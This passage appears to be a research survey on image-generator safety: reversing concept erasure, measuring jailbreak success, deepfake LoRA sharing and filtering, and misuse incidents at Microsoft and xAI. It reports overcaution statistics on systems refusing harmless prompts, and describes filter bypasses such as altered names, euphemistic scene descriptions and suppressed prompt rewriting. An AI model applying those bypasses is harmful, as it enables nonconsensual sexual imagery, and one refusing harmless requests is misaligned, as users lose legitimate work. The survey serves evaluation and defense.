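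UCE held up best in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests but was the weakest method against learned vectors in Lu and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible because Suriyakumar and colleagues prompted the models with the concept's ordinary name. UCE redirects that name but doesn't change the layers that process the picture. Ordinary training on other pictures does little to reconnect the name to the concept, so the redirection survives. The results with learned vectors suggest that the model's visual knowledge of the concept can survive too.

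The team offers a mathematical explanation for a simplified, linear diffusion model. Training on new pictures pushes the weights in certain directions. If those directions overlap with the ones that the erasure suppressed, the concept starts to return. In the simplified model, the size of the change in the suppressed directions is at least

2 · √(1 − aₜ) · √γ / (aₜ · λ + 1 − aₜ)

Here γ measures the overlap, and λ is the largest variance of the new pictures along the suppressed directions. If aₜ is 0.9 and γ is 0.01, the minimum change is about 0.06 when λ is 1 and about 0.33 when λ is 0.1. So a small overlap can have a large effect when the new pictures vary little in the suppressed directions, because the data do not counteract the change.

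The result is only suggestive, because it assumes a linear model and the researchers leave open whether it extends to real generators. They also write that any overlap is enough, but γ measures the *smallest* overlap among the training directions. If even one direction has no overlap with the suppressed ones, γ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

### Relearning from a few pictures

Training on the erased concept itself is a more direct test. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduces MemoRa, a method that uses inversion to turn a few pictures of the concept into more, then trains a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a large model without changing its original weights. The paper uses MemoRa to measure how easily a concept returns.

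For nudity, MemoRa raised the rate on ESD's model from 20.4% to 68.3%, but on UCE's model only from 21.8% to 36.6%. MACE and AdvUnlearn both reached 24.7%. Scissorhands stayed at 0%, and EraseDiff rose from 0% to only 7.0%. The MemoRa paper calls easily reversed erasure "short-term" forgetting and resistant erasure "long-term" forgetting.

The two most resistant models had also lost much of their general ability. The original model had an FID of 17 (lower is better), compared with 129 for Scissorhands' model and 233 for EraseDiff's. The relearning also improved EraseDiff's model on ordinary pictures, cutting its FID to 59, which suggests that the erasure had removed far more than nudity. After the relearning, EraseDiff's model rarely produced nudity from ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on it rose from 2.1% to 47.2%, so testing with ordinary prompts alone would have missed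 most of the change.

As with learned vectors, these results call for caution because the training pictures show the model what the concept looks like. The large differences between methods are more informative than any single rate, because every model received the same kind of help.

### Attacks on erased Flux models

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, tested erasure on Flux, a family of open-weight models that Black Forest Labs released after Stable Diffusion 1.4. Flux uses a different text encoder, T5, in which the vector for a word depends much more on the rest of the sentence. This undermines attacks like Ring-A-Bell. When they computed Ring-A-Bell's "nudity" direction with CLIP, the closest words all related to being undressed, but with T5 they were unrelated words such as "matter" and "taking".

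On Flux, the erasure methods studied in the ReFlux paper mainly reduce attention, the weight that each part of the picture gives to the words for the concept. The ReFlux attack trains a 3.57-megabyte LoRA to raise that attention again, with limits that stop it from distorting the rest of the picture. The training also uses ESD's target with the minus sign changed to a plus, which amplifies whatever response to the concept's name the erasure left behind.

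The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity on 109 I2P prompts.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 [dev], nothing erased | 44.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD, stronger version | 14.7% | 70.6% | 89.9% |
| MACE | 30.3% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| EraseAnything, designed for Flux | 29.4% | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

The attack also raised the rate on the unedited model from 44.0% to 100%, so its results mix recovery of the erased concept with a general effect that would make any version of Flux more explicit. Compared with that 100%, ConceptPrune's 72.5% is better than it looks. The results without an attack are as worrying, since MACE and EraseAnything still let through about 30% of these prompts. Another method, EAP, had no measurable effect on nudity.

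UnlearnDiffAtk nearly matched ReFlux's success rate without changing the model, but it took more than 20 minutes per prompt. ReFlux needs training only once per concept, and then each picture takes about half a minute, the normal generation time. For someone who wants many pictures, this difference in speed matters more than a few percentage points in success rate.

Artistic styles were harder to restore. After ReFlux, the classifier ranked Van Gogh's style first for only 4% to 20% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method, and in the top three for 22% to 68%. Picasso's style came back more often, ranking first for up to 68% of the pictures.

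## How attack success is measured

Most success rates in research on jailbreaks and concept erasure come from automated judges, and people usually check only a sample of the images. An attack's measured success rate can change by tens of percentage points when researchers change the judge, the number of attempts or the definition of success.

### What counts as a success

An attack fully succeeds when the safeguards let it through, the picture is prohibited, and the picture shows what the attacker asked for. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) included all three conditions in their formal definition. They tested five attacks on open models, using one AI model to check prompts, a classifier to check images and GPT-4o to judge the results. People then verified the harmful pictures.

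On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Perception-Guided Jailbreak got 51.75% of its prompts past both checks, but only 5.75% also produced a picture counted as harmful, and people confirmed 5.50%. SneakyPrompt got 7.00% of its prompts through. All of those produced pictures counted as harmful, and people confirmed 6.75%. Perception-Guided Jailbreak's success rate is therefore about seven times SneakyPrompt's if success means passing the checks, but slightly lower if the picture must also be harmful.

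Several studies leave out a condition for success. The original tests of SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer counted a picture as a success if it resembled the request, even if it wasn't prohibited. IESBench, a benchmark of instructions drawn on pictures, counts any request the model doesn't refuse as a success. Its success rates fell when the team counted only high-risk edits.

Jin and colleagues don't require pictures to match the request when they calculate attack success rate (ASR). They report the match separately, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only 30% to 58% of the pictures matched, depending on the attack. Zheng and colleagues also report it separately for JANUS, as an average CLIP score. Leaving the match out of the ASR makes an attack look more successful, but this matters less to a company, because a prohibited picture breaks the rules even if the user wanted a different one.

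### Several attempts per prompt

ASR-N needs only one success among N images, so it rises with N. If each image succeeds independently with probability p, then

ASR-N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each sample independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ASR-1 is 20%, ASR-4 is about 59% and ASR-8 is about 83%. The rate rises only because the attacker gets more attempts at the same model. Mustafa and colleagues defend ASR-4 as realistic because users often generate several samples from one prompt.

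Prompts differ in how often they work, so the formula usually overestimates the gain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS had an ASR-1 of 12.40%. The formula predicts an ASR-8 of 65%, but the measured figure was 43.15%, probably because some prompts succeed often and others almost never do.

In the same results, the ASR-N reported for QFA, the strongest earlier attack in that test, does not match the metric's definition. Zheng and colleagues define ASR-N as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the share of those that then succeed. For QFA, this gives 37.00% × 28.65%, or 10.6%, but they report 25.30%. For JANUS it gives 44.0%, close to the published figure, so JANUS's lead may be larger than reported.

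### The I2P prompts

Much of this research takes its test prompts from the I2P set, which contains 4,703 prompts from real users. The prompts cover seven categories of inappropriate content, and many contain no explicit words.

When Jin and colleagues had people relabel the set, the relabellers classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant and 35.1% as copyright problems, a category that I2P doesn't have. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. However, the new labels describe the prompts, and a prompt that reads as harmless can still produce an unsafe picture.

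A low success rate on I2P can mean that the prompts rarely ask for anything prohibited. Researchers also use different subsets of I2P. For example, nudity tests of erased models have used 95, 109 or 142 prompts.

### NudeNet and its threshold

NudeNet gives each body part it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose which parts count as nudity and the minimum score required. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset false alarms. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) changes the NudeNet version, the body parts and the threshold between its tests to match earlier work on each benchmark.

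Which body parts count as nudity can reverse a conclusion about whether erasure worked. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tests erasure on a generator that isn't a diffusion model, reports a separate count for each body part. Of the 1,042 detections in the original model's images for the I2P prompts, 711 were armpits, bellies or feet. Editing the model with UCE cut total detections by 38%, to 646, but detections of female breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses rose from 303 to 345.

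Two studies each scored their pictures twice. *VisualErase* (2026), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, compares NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 with a stricter rule. The stricter rule combines NudeNet with two questions to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, and requires recognisable explicit anatomy. Each cell shows the success rate under NudeNet, then under the stricter rule.

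| Model | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vector | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.1% → 35.6% | 100% → 39.8% | 32.4% → 3.5% | 100% → 42.4% |
| ESD | 21.2% → 2.5% | 76.1% → 5.6% | 74.7% → 46.5% | 86.4% → 39.0% |
| UCE | 24.6% → 0% | 78.9% → 7.7% | 49.3% → 14.8% | 97.5% → 41.5% |
| STEREO | 3.4% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% | 16.9% → 0.7% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 1.7% → 0% | 30.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.5% → 0% |

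Most of UnlearnDiffAtk's apparent success against erased models disappears. This weakens the evidence that text attacks recover erased nudity, though it doesn't affect the results for objects and artistic styles. Ring-A-Bell still succeeded against ESD 20.0% of the time, and the attacks that supply a learned vector or starting noise often kept about half of their success rate.

NudeNet's false alarms on the VisualErase model included blurred areas, male torsos, armour and puppets. However, the team's own method, VisualErase, scores much better under the new rule, which counts strong blurring as successful erasure, and VisualErase sometimes blurs images this way. The team set the rule's thresholds using only 83 labelled pictures, on which it made no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones.

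*TEA* (2026) found a similar gap on FLUX.1 [dev] before any erasure. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the pictures made from MMA-Diffusion's prompts and LlavaGuard flagged 11.50%. For Ring-A-Bell's prompts, the figures were 72.15% and 46.84%. The team inspected some of the pictures that NudeNet had flagged after erasure and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard may undercount, since it caught only 44.9% of unsafe pictures in Jin and colleagues' tests, which covered many kinds of harm. The true rates probably lie between the two classifiers' figures.

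### Other automated judges

Jin and colleagues also tested Q16, MHSC (the "MultiHeaded" checker in *UnsafeBench*) and newer tools on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless AI-generated pictures that people had labelled.

| Judge | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| MHSC | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Azure's image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
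| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

CLIP similarity does not measure harm, although some studies rely on it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a picture of a clothed person can score highly against a prompt for a nude one, because the picture and the prompt share most of their content.

Classifiers for erased objects and people also make errors. *VisualErase* reports that a standard classifier often labels fishing scenes and generic fish as tench, which may have inflated the success rates of earlier attacks at recovering tench. With celebrities, a picture without a face counts as successful erasure. According to *TEA*, ESD's edited models drew a detectable face in only 66% to 74% of the pictures meant to show erased celebrities.

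### Comparing AI judges with people

Large multimodal models match human judgments more often, but their results depend on the instructions they are given. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) asked GPT-4, "Is this image toxic or unsafe?", while White Circle's team gave its judge much stricter criteria.

Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on pictures of harmful text with those of three volunteers. They agreed 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

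κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ of 0.85 implies that agreement by chance would be about 50%. Harmful text is probably easier to judge than borderline nudity or a hateful symbol, so this result may not carry over to other content.

Even a good judge distorts very low and very high success rates. If r is the true success rate,

measured rate = r × share of unsafe pictures caught + (1 − r) × share of harmless pictures flagged

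With GPT-4o's error rates from the table, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as 3.7%, and a true rate of 50% as 44.7%. False alarms therefore matter most on well-defended services, where real successes are rare, which is a strong reason to have people confirm every reported success there. Jin and colleagues did so, but the confirmed rate never exceeded GPT-4o's, which suggests that people reviewed only what GPT-4o had flagged and couldn't find the successes it missed.

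Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, concluded that the usual detectors and quality scores don't measure erasure reliably. They trained a new detector and retested ten erasure methods, most of which did poorly, especially at resisting attacks and preserving other content.

### Why rates from different studies rarely compare

Reported success rates for Perception-Guided Jailbreak vary widely across studies, each of which chose its own filters, prompts and judge. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports an average of 91.5% on six generators. Jin and colleagues measured 1.75% to 6.00% on seven open models. Zheng and colleagues found an ASR-8 of 17.15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 2.13% on DALL·E 3. White Circle's team got 96% on an open model and 0% on DALL·E 3.

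The target model alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Many papers still test Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, to compare their results with earlier ones. In *TEA*, three sets of attack prompts produced nudity 86% to 98% of the time on that model with no concepts erased, but 38% to 47% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Commercial services are more relevant targets, but companies change them without notice, which may be why MacPrompt later failed on DALL·E 3.

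The number of requests also matters, and a success rate per prompt can hide it. RISE sent 4,000 requests to each service, while Mirage stopped after 20 queries.

Many studies don't report how often the unmodified prompt succeeds. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the attack added anything. Under *VisualErase*'s stricter scoring, plain prompts produced nudity 35.6% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised this only to 39.8%. Even that gain may be overstated, because a case counted as successful if either the plain prompt or the attack worked.

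Averaging attack success over categories treats unequal harms as equal. T2VSafetyBench, a set of video prompts, includes both copyrighted material and explicit sexual content, and a study that draws 50 prompts from each category weights them equally. A service that blocks sexual content but allows copies of cartoon characters could score the same as one that does the reverse. Results by category are more useful, though they are often based on few prompts.

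### Blocking harmless requests

A safeguard that refused every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so evaluations also need to report the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and 0.1% of them are prohibited. A checker that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would let 500 prohibited requests through and block 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of the blocked requests would be prohibited.

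Prompt filters can miss many prohibited prompts or block many harmless ones. Jin and colleagues tested filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and a large set of prohibited ones. GPT-4o caught 90.8% of the prohibited prompts but flagged 54.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 0.14% of the harmless prompts but caught just 43.8% of the prohibited ones. At these rates, if about 10,000 of 10 million requests were prohibited, GPT-4o would miss about 900 prohibited requests and block 5.5 million harmless ones, while the moderation service would miss about 5,600 and block 14,000.

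In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as scenes from violent video games, and 1,785 harmful ones. They tested five systems on all the harmful prompts and 1,800 of the harmless ones, with smaller samples for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. A harmful prompt counted as handled safely if the system refused it or if at least two of three AI models classified the picture as harmless.

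| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898, but DALL·E 3's developer interface was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro refused harmless ones more often than harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, both systems refused a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic version.

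The refusal rates in OVERT are much higher than ordinary users would see because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. The five systems tested are also older than the generators that OpenAI and Google now offer. Refusal rates were lower in Alibaba's 2026 benchmark, which also includes borderline harmless prompts, than most of those in OVERT.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For illegal activities, this cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

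## Open-weight models, uncensored checkpoints and LoRA add-ons

Once a developer publishes a generator's weights, users can run it without its prompt filter or safety checker. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that licence terms do little to prevent this, because a developer can't enforce them on a downloaded copy.

### From retraining to downloading

Changes to the weights are harder to undo, but retraining on a modest number of pictures can restore what a developer removed, as it did with erased concepts in laboratory tests. Some people publish the complete set of retrained weights as an "uncensored" checkpoint.

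Most people share LoRA files, which are much smaller than full model checkpoints. A user loads one alongside the original model, which then draws a particular person, object or style far more reliably.

Sharing sites let one person do this retraining and everyone else download the resulting file. The largest such site for images is Civitai, founded in 2022, which had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) report in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that 94% of the models and other files published there by January 2025 were add-ons and 4% were complete models.

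### What people share and request

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models and add-ons made to copy real people. They found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. About 80% were LoRAs. Some of the people copied were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Model descriptions and tutorials suggested that training such a LoRA could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

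The team also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 reproduced a real person's likeness, and 96% of those depicted a woman. On Civitai, the models of women accounted for 98% of the downloads.

One account had published 975 of the "celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one. Banning a few accounts would therefore remove many files, but people could still download copies first.

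The study doesn't show how many sexual pictures people made, because that happens on private computers. Few of the models had openly sexual tags, but uploaders had a reason to avoid them because Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people. Hawkins and colleagues considered it a loophole that this rule covered only what the site displayed, not what a model could produce after download.

Wagner and Cetinic studied 40 million images that users had posted publicly on Civitai. The share rated as adult rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures probably overstate the amount of pornography, because the study seems to count everything above the site's mildest rating, and the next rating up includes revealing clothes. Wagner and Cetinic also found 33,804 add-ons that Civitai had flagged as copying a real person, about 15% of all add-ons and close to the Oxford count.

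Civitai also let users post bounties, which are small payments for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 48% were for adult content. Of the 323 requests to copy a real person, 289 concerned women and 31 men. Only 24 of these requests were openly sexual, but a requester who receives a LoRA can use it for anything.

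Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but they continued. The site was also supposed to show a notice limiting these requests to non-sexual pictures. The notice appeared on 86% of the requests that weren't openly sexual but only 58% of those that were.

### Video models on the same path

Kamachee and colleagues argue that open-weight video models are repeating what happened with images after 2022. They counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in ordinary and adult searches on Reddit and Civitai. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the adult results on Reddit but only 16% of the ordinary ones. On Civitai it dominated both categories, with 94% of the adult videos and 91% of the ordinary ones.

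These counts are a rough measure of abuse because they cover adult content in general, most of which may show nobody real. But the models do have the capability needed for abuse. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) notes that Wan and Tencent's Hunyuan can both turn a single photograph into a short clip.

The developers of the ten families published little about prevention. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering adult material out of the training data, and the developers of CogVideoX mentioned filtering only in an email to the researchers. None of the ten reported testing what their model could produce after someone retrained it, which is the most important test for a downloadable model.

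### Payment companies force a change

Card payment processors caused the largest change at the sharing sites. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 and paused card payments from 23 May, according to *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* by the technology news site 404 Media. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. It said in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

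Other companies followed within weeks. Tensor.Art, another sharing site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also because of payment processors (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, 2025). Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July. *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (Civitai, 2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its online generator. The new terms can bind websites but have little effect on copies that people already have.

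Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them, but users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The re-uploads 404 Media found equal about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The ban made the files harder to find, although nobody knows how many remain on private computers.

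*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of such resources on the message board 4chan spiked two months after the ban, and suggests that sharing may have moved there. However, its count of requests for pictures covers only June to November 2025. If its count of resources covers the same months, the study has no figures from before the ban to compare with.

Hugging Face also hosts apps that run in a browser, so users don't need to download anything. In July 2026 the European organisation AI Forensics reported that seven of the nine most-used image-editing apps there produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that only 3% had any moderation, apparently out of a larger group than those nine. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner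 for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the French police's reporting service for illegal content.

### Filtering the training data

The remedy researchers and child-safety groups propose most often is keeping the material out of the training set. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, because a generator can combine subjects that appear only separately in its training data. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

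In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data works as a defense. They could not experiment with the illegal material itself, so they used a lawful substitute, a child wearing glasses. They removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures of glasses, and checked whether the trained model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

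They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. In a dataset of 2 billion pictures, 7% of which show children, it would miss about 8 million pictures of children.

The team then trained small generators from scratch on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, using each dataset with and without the filter. Paid raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The team measured how many prompts were needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming, as the ASR-N formula does, that attempts are independent.

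Users who could only type prompts needed at most 12 with the filtered models, so more than one prompt in five worked. An automated prompt search cut this to nine on the smaller dataset and seven on the larger. Still, raters were much less confident about the filtered models' pictures and judged the children in them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without the filter.

A short retraining removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered model then needed one more prompt than the unfiltered one on the smaller dataset and no more on the larger.

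A better detector would not have prevented this. To imitate perfect filtering, the team chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained a LoRA on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. A model can therefore learn a subject from a small set of images even if it had no trace of that subject before.

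Filtering also had side effects. On the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds, and on both datasets its pictures of mothers showed older women.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Their stand-in for the real material can't show how hard that material would be to produce, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. They expect larger training sets to weaken the filter, because more pictures would slip through. They also tested the filter alone, whereas a hosted service would add other checks.

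In 2022, Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but the model could still produce some nudity. Users complained that it was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and adult content, and many went back to version 1. The next major release, Stable Diffusion XL, came out in July 2023 with no published details about adult material in its training data. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai.

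| Generation | Retrained models tagged as adult | Adult models per ordinary model | Results for three adult search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | More than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | More than 300,000 |

The reported association between filtering and less adult use is strong, but the ratios imply that version 2 also had only about 930 ordinary retrained models, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. Most of the fall in adult models therefore coincided with a collapse in the model's overall popularity. The filter may have caused some of that collapse, but a developer can't count on users abandoning the next filtered model if it is good at other things.

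The two studies are compatible. One determined person can retrain a filtered model, but most people will use a retrained version only if a site offers it for download. The value of filtering an open model therefore depends heavily on what the sharing sites allow. Developers could also make retraining harder. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on adult content while still letting the model learn harmless subjects.

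### Whether to release the weights

The case for open weights is that they spread control over a powerful technology beyond a few companies and let outsiders study its safety. Most research on concept erasure would have been impossible if Stable Diffusion had not been downloadable. Supporters can also argue that withholding or restricting one more model achieves little, since people already have capable ones on their computers.

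Kamachee and colleagues, who don't want to prohibit open models, reject that last argument. They point out that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may stop them. Part of their evidence comes from online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The analogy is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative.

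The Oxford figures suggest more directly that each release matters. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "celebrity" models on Civitai jumped that month. In the hand-labelled sample from the site, 35% of the Flux add-ons copied a real person, compared with 11% of those for Stable Diffusion. Civitai was growing anyway, so Flux may not explain the whole jump, but a better model evidently attracted people making these add-ons even though older models were free.

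### Laws aimed at the tools

Most laws in this area concern pictures. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain's Online Safety Act covered sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and the government later announced plans to criminalise making them. A LoRA file contains no picture, so such laws don't obviously reach the person who trains or hosts one. These laws also fit some pictures better than others, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, because face swaps and edits start from an image of a real person, while a fully generated picture may involve no real person.

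A few measures target the tools. An Arkansas law passed in April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards", so it could apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. Because the offence depends on what the tool was designed for, it fits an add-on trained to produce such material better than a general model that someone misuses.

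It can be hard to prove what a file is for. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) collected data on 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform and found detailed training information for fewer than a quarter of them. Moderators also can't just run a suspicious file to see what it draws, because the output might itself be illegal. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) therefore tests add-ons without generating any images. It examines how an add-on shifts the model's internal features, which differ between harmless and explicit add-ons.

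## The record of misuse of hosted generators, 2023 to 2026

A company that hosts a generator controls the weights, the filters and the account records. When people misuse the service, it matters whether they evaded a safeguard, found none, or found one that the company had set to allow what they wanted.

### Microsoft's image services

Microsoft put DALL·E 3 into Bing Image Creator, a free service, in autumn 2023. Within days people were posting pictures of cartoon characters flying aeroplanes towards the World Trade Center. 404 Media found that Microsoft had blocked the obvious phrases, but that users got the same scene by describing what it looked like. Members of the message board 4chan also shared instructions for making racist pictures with the service. Microsoft tightened its filters, and users then complained that it refused harmless requests.

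The Washington Post reported a similar evasion that December. Josh McDuffie, a Canadian artist, had found a wording that produced gory pictures of politicians and other people by replacing violent words with descriptions of harmless things that look the same. He had reported it to Microsoft's bug-bounty programme, which rejected the report. Perception-Guided Jailbreak, which appeared the following year, automated much the same substitution.

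In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. According to The Verge, one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. X blocked searches for her name for several days. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, another service that used DALL·E 3. Designer's filter rejected Swift's name, but members got past it by altering the name slightly and describing the scene without sexual terms. Misspellings may therefore have worked on this newer product, although they never worked on DALL·E 2 in laboratory tests.

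Microsoft strengthened the text filter within days, and 404 Media found that the method had stopped working. But nobody proved that the pictures that spread on X came from Designer. Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce them and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. The Telegram messages show what members recommended to each other, so they are good evidence of a loophole but weaker evidence of how any particular picture was made.

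Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had warned the company before the Swift pictures appeared. He said that in December 2023 he found a flaw that let users get past DALL·E 3's safeguards, and that Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete a public letter he had written to OpenAI's board. He then wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. OpenAI replied that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

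In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that Microsoft's generator added violent or sexual content to requests that hadn't asked for any, so users could get such content without trying to evade the filters. CNBC reported that Microsoft soon blocked several of the prompts he had used. Jones's earlier claim remains disputed, but Microsoft's change gives this one some support.

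In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had stolen access keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service and resold access to others. According to Microsoft, their software sent requests to DALL·E and tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts. Villa and colleagues had found that this rewriting softened harsh prompts, so suppressing it would remove a safeguard. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the group's customers had made intimate pictures of celebrities. The company revoked the stolen keys, added safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used.

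### Bikini pictures from general chatbots

WIRED reported in December 2025 that Reddit users were trading advice on how to get Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Reddit banned the main forum, which had more than 200,000 followers. In its own small test, WIRED got both chatbots to do this with plain requests.

Neither company's reply suggests that a technical safeguard failed. OpenAI told WIRED that it had relaxed its rules that year for adult bodies in non-sexual settings, although its policies still prohibited altering someone's likeness without consent. Google pointed to its ban on sexually explicit content. A bikini picture isn't explicit, so a safety checker enforcing that ban would pass it, and no checker can detect whether the woman consented.

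### The Grok editing wave

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the same kind of edit on X, the social network xAI owned at the time. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the altered picture publicly.

xAI had already made sexual content a selling point. It introduced a "Spicy" mode in August 2025, which TechSpot describes as designed to produce adult content. Users could turn AI-generated images into sexualised video clips with it. According to the state of Virginia, X then opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports.

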